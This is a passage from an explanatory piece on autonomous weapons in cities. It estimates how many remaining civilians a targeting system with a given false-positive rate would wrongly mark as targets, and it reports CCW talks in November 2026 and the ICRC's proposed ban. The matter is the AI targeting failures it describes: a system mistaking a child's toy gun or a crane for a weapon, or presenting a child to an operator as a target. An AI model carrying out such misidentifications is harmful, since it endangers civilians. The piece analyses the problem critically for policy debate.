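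Some civilians remain in a city after an evacuation. Suppose 98 per cent of a district's civilians leave after a warning. The 198 who stay are still legally civilians, and many of them will be old, ill or disabled, or caring for someone who is. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the system would wrongly identify about 10 of them as targets. The rate might be higher for people with crutches, wheelchairs or handcarts, who are rare in training pictures. If it were 20 per cent for them, and most of those who stayed had one of these aids, the number would be closer to 40.

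Limiting the type of target works better in a city. A child with a toy gun could not match the target profile of a weapon that attacks only radars or tanks. Such a weapon can still misidentify a crane as a missile launcher, or correctly hit a tank beside a block of flats, so the duty to spare bystanders remains. It would also be of little use against fighters on foot, who are often the reason for attacking a city.

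### What states decided in November 2026

Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A June draft analysed by Sari requires human judgement and control suited to the context, but doesn't specify which parts of choosing a target a machine may perform.

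The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. The existing law of war applies until the states agree.

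The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict all others. A ban on targeting people would rule out a weapon that could attack a child because it mistook a toy for a rifle, and nobody would have to prove an error rate first. The ban would not cover a decision-support system that makes the same mistake and presents the child to an operator as a target for approval.
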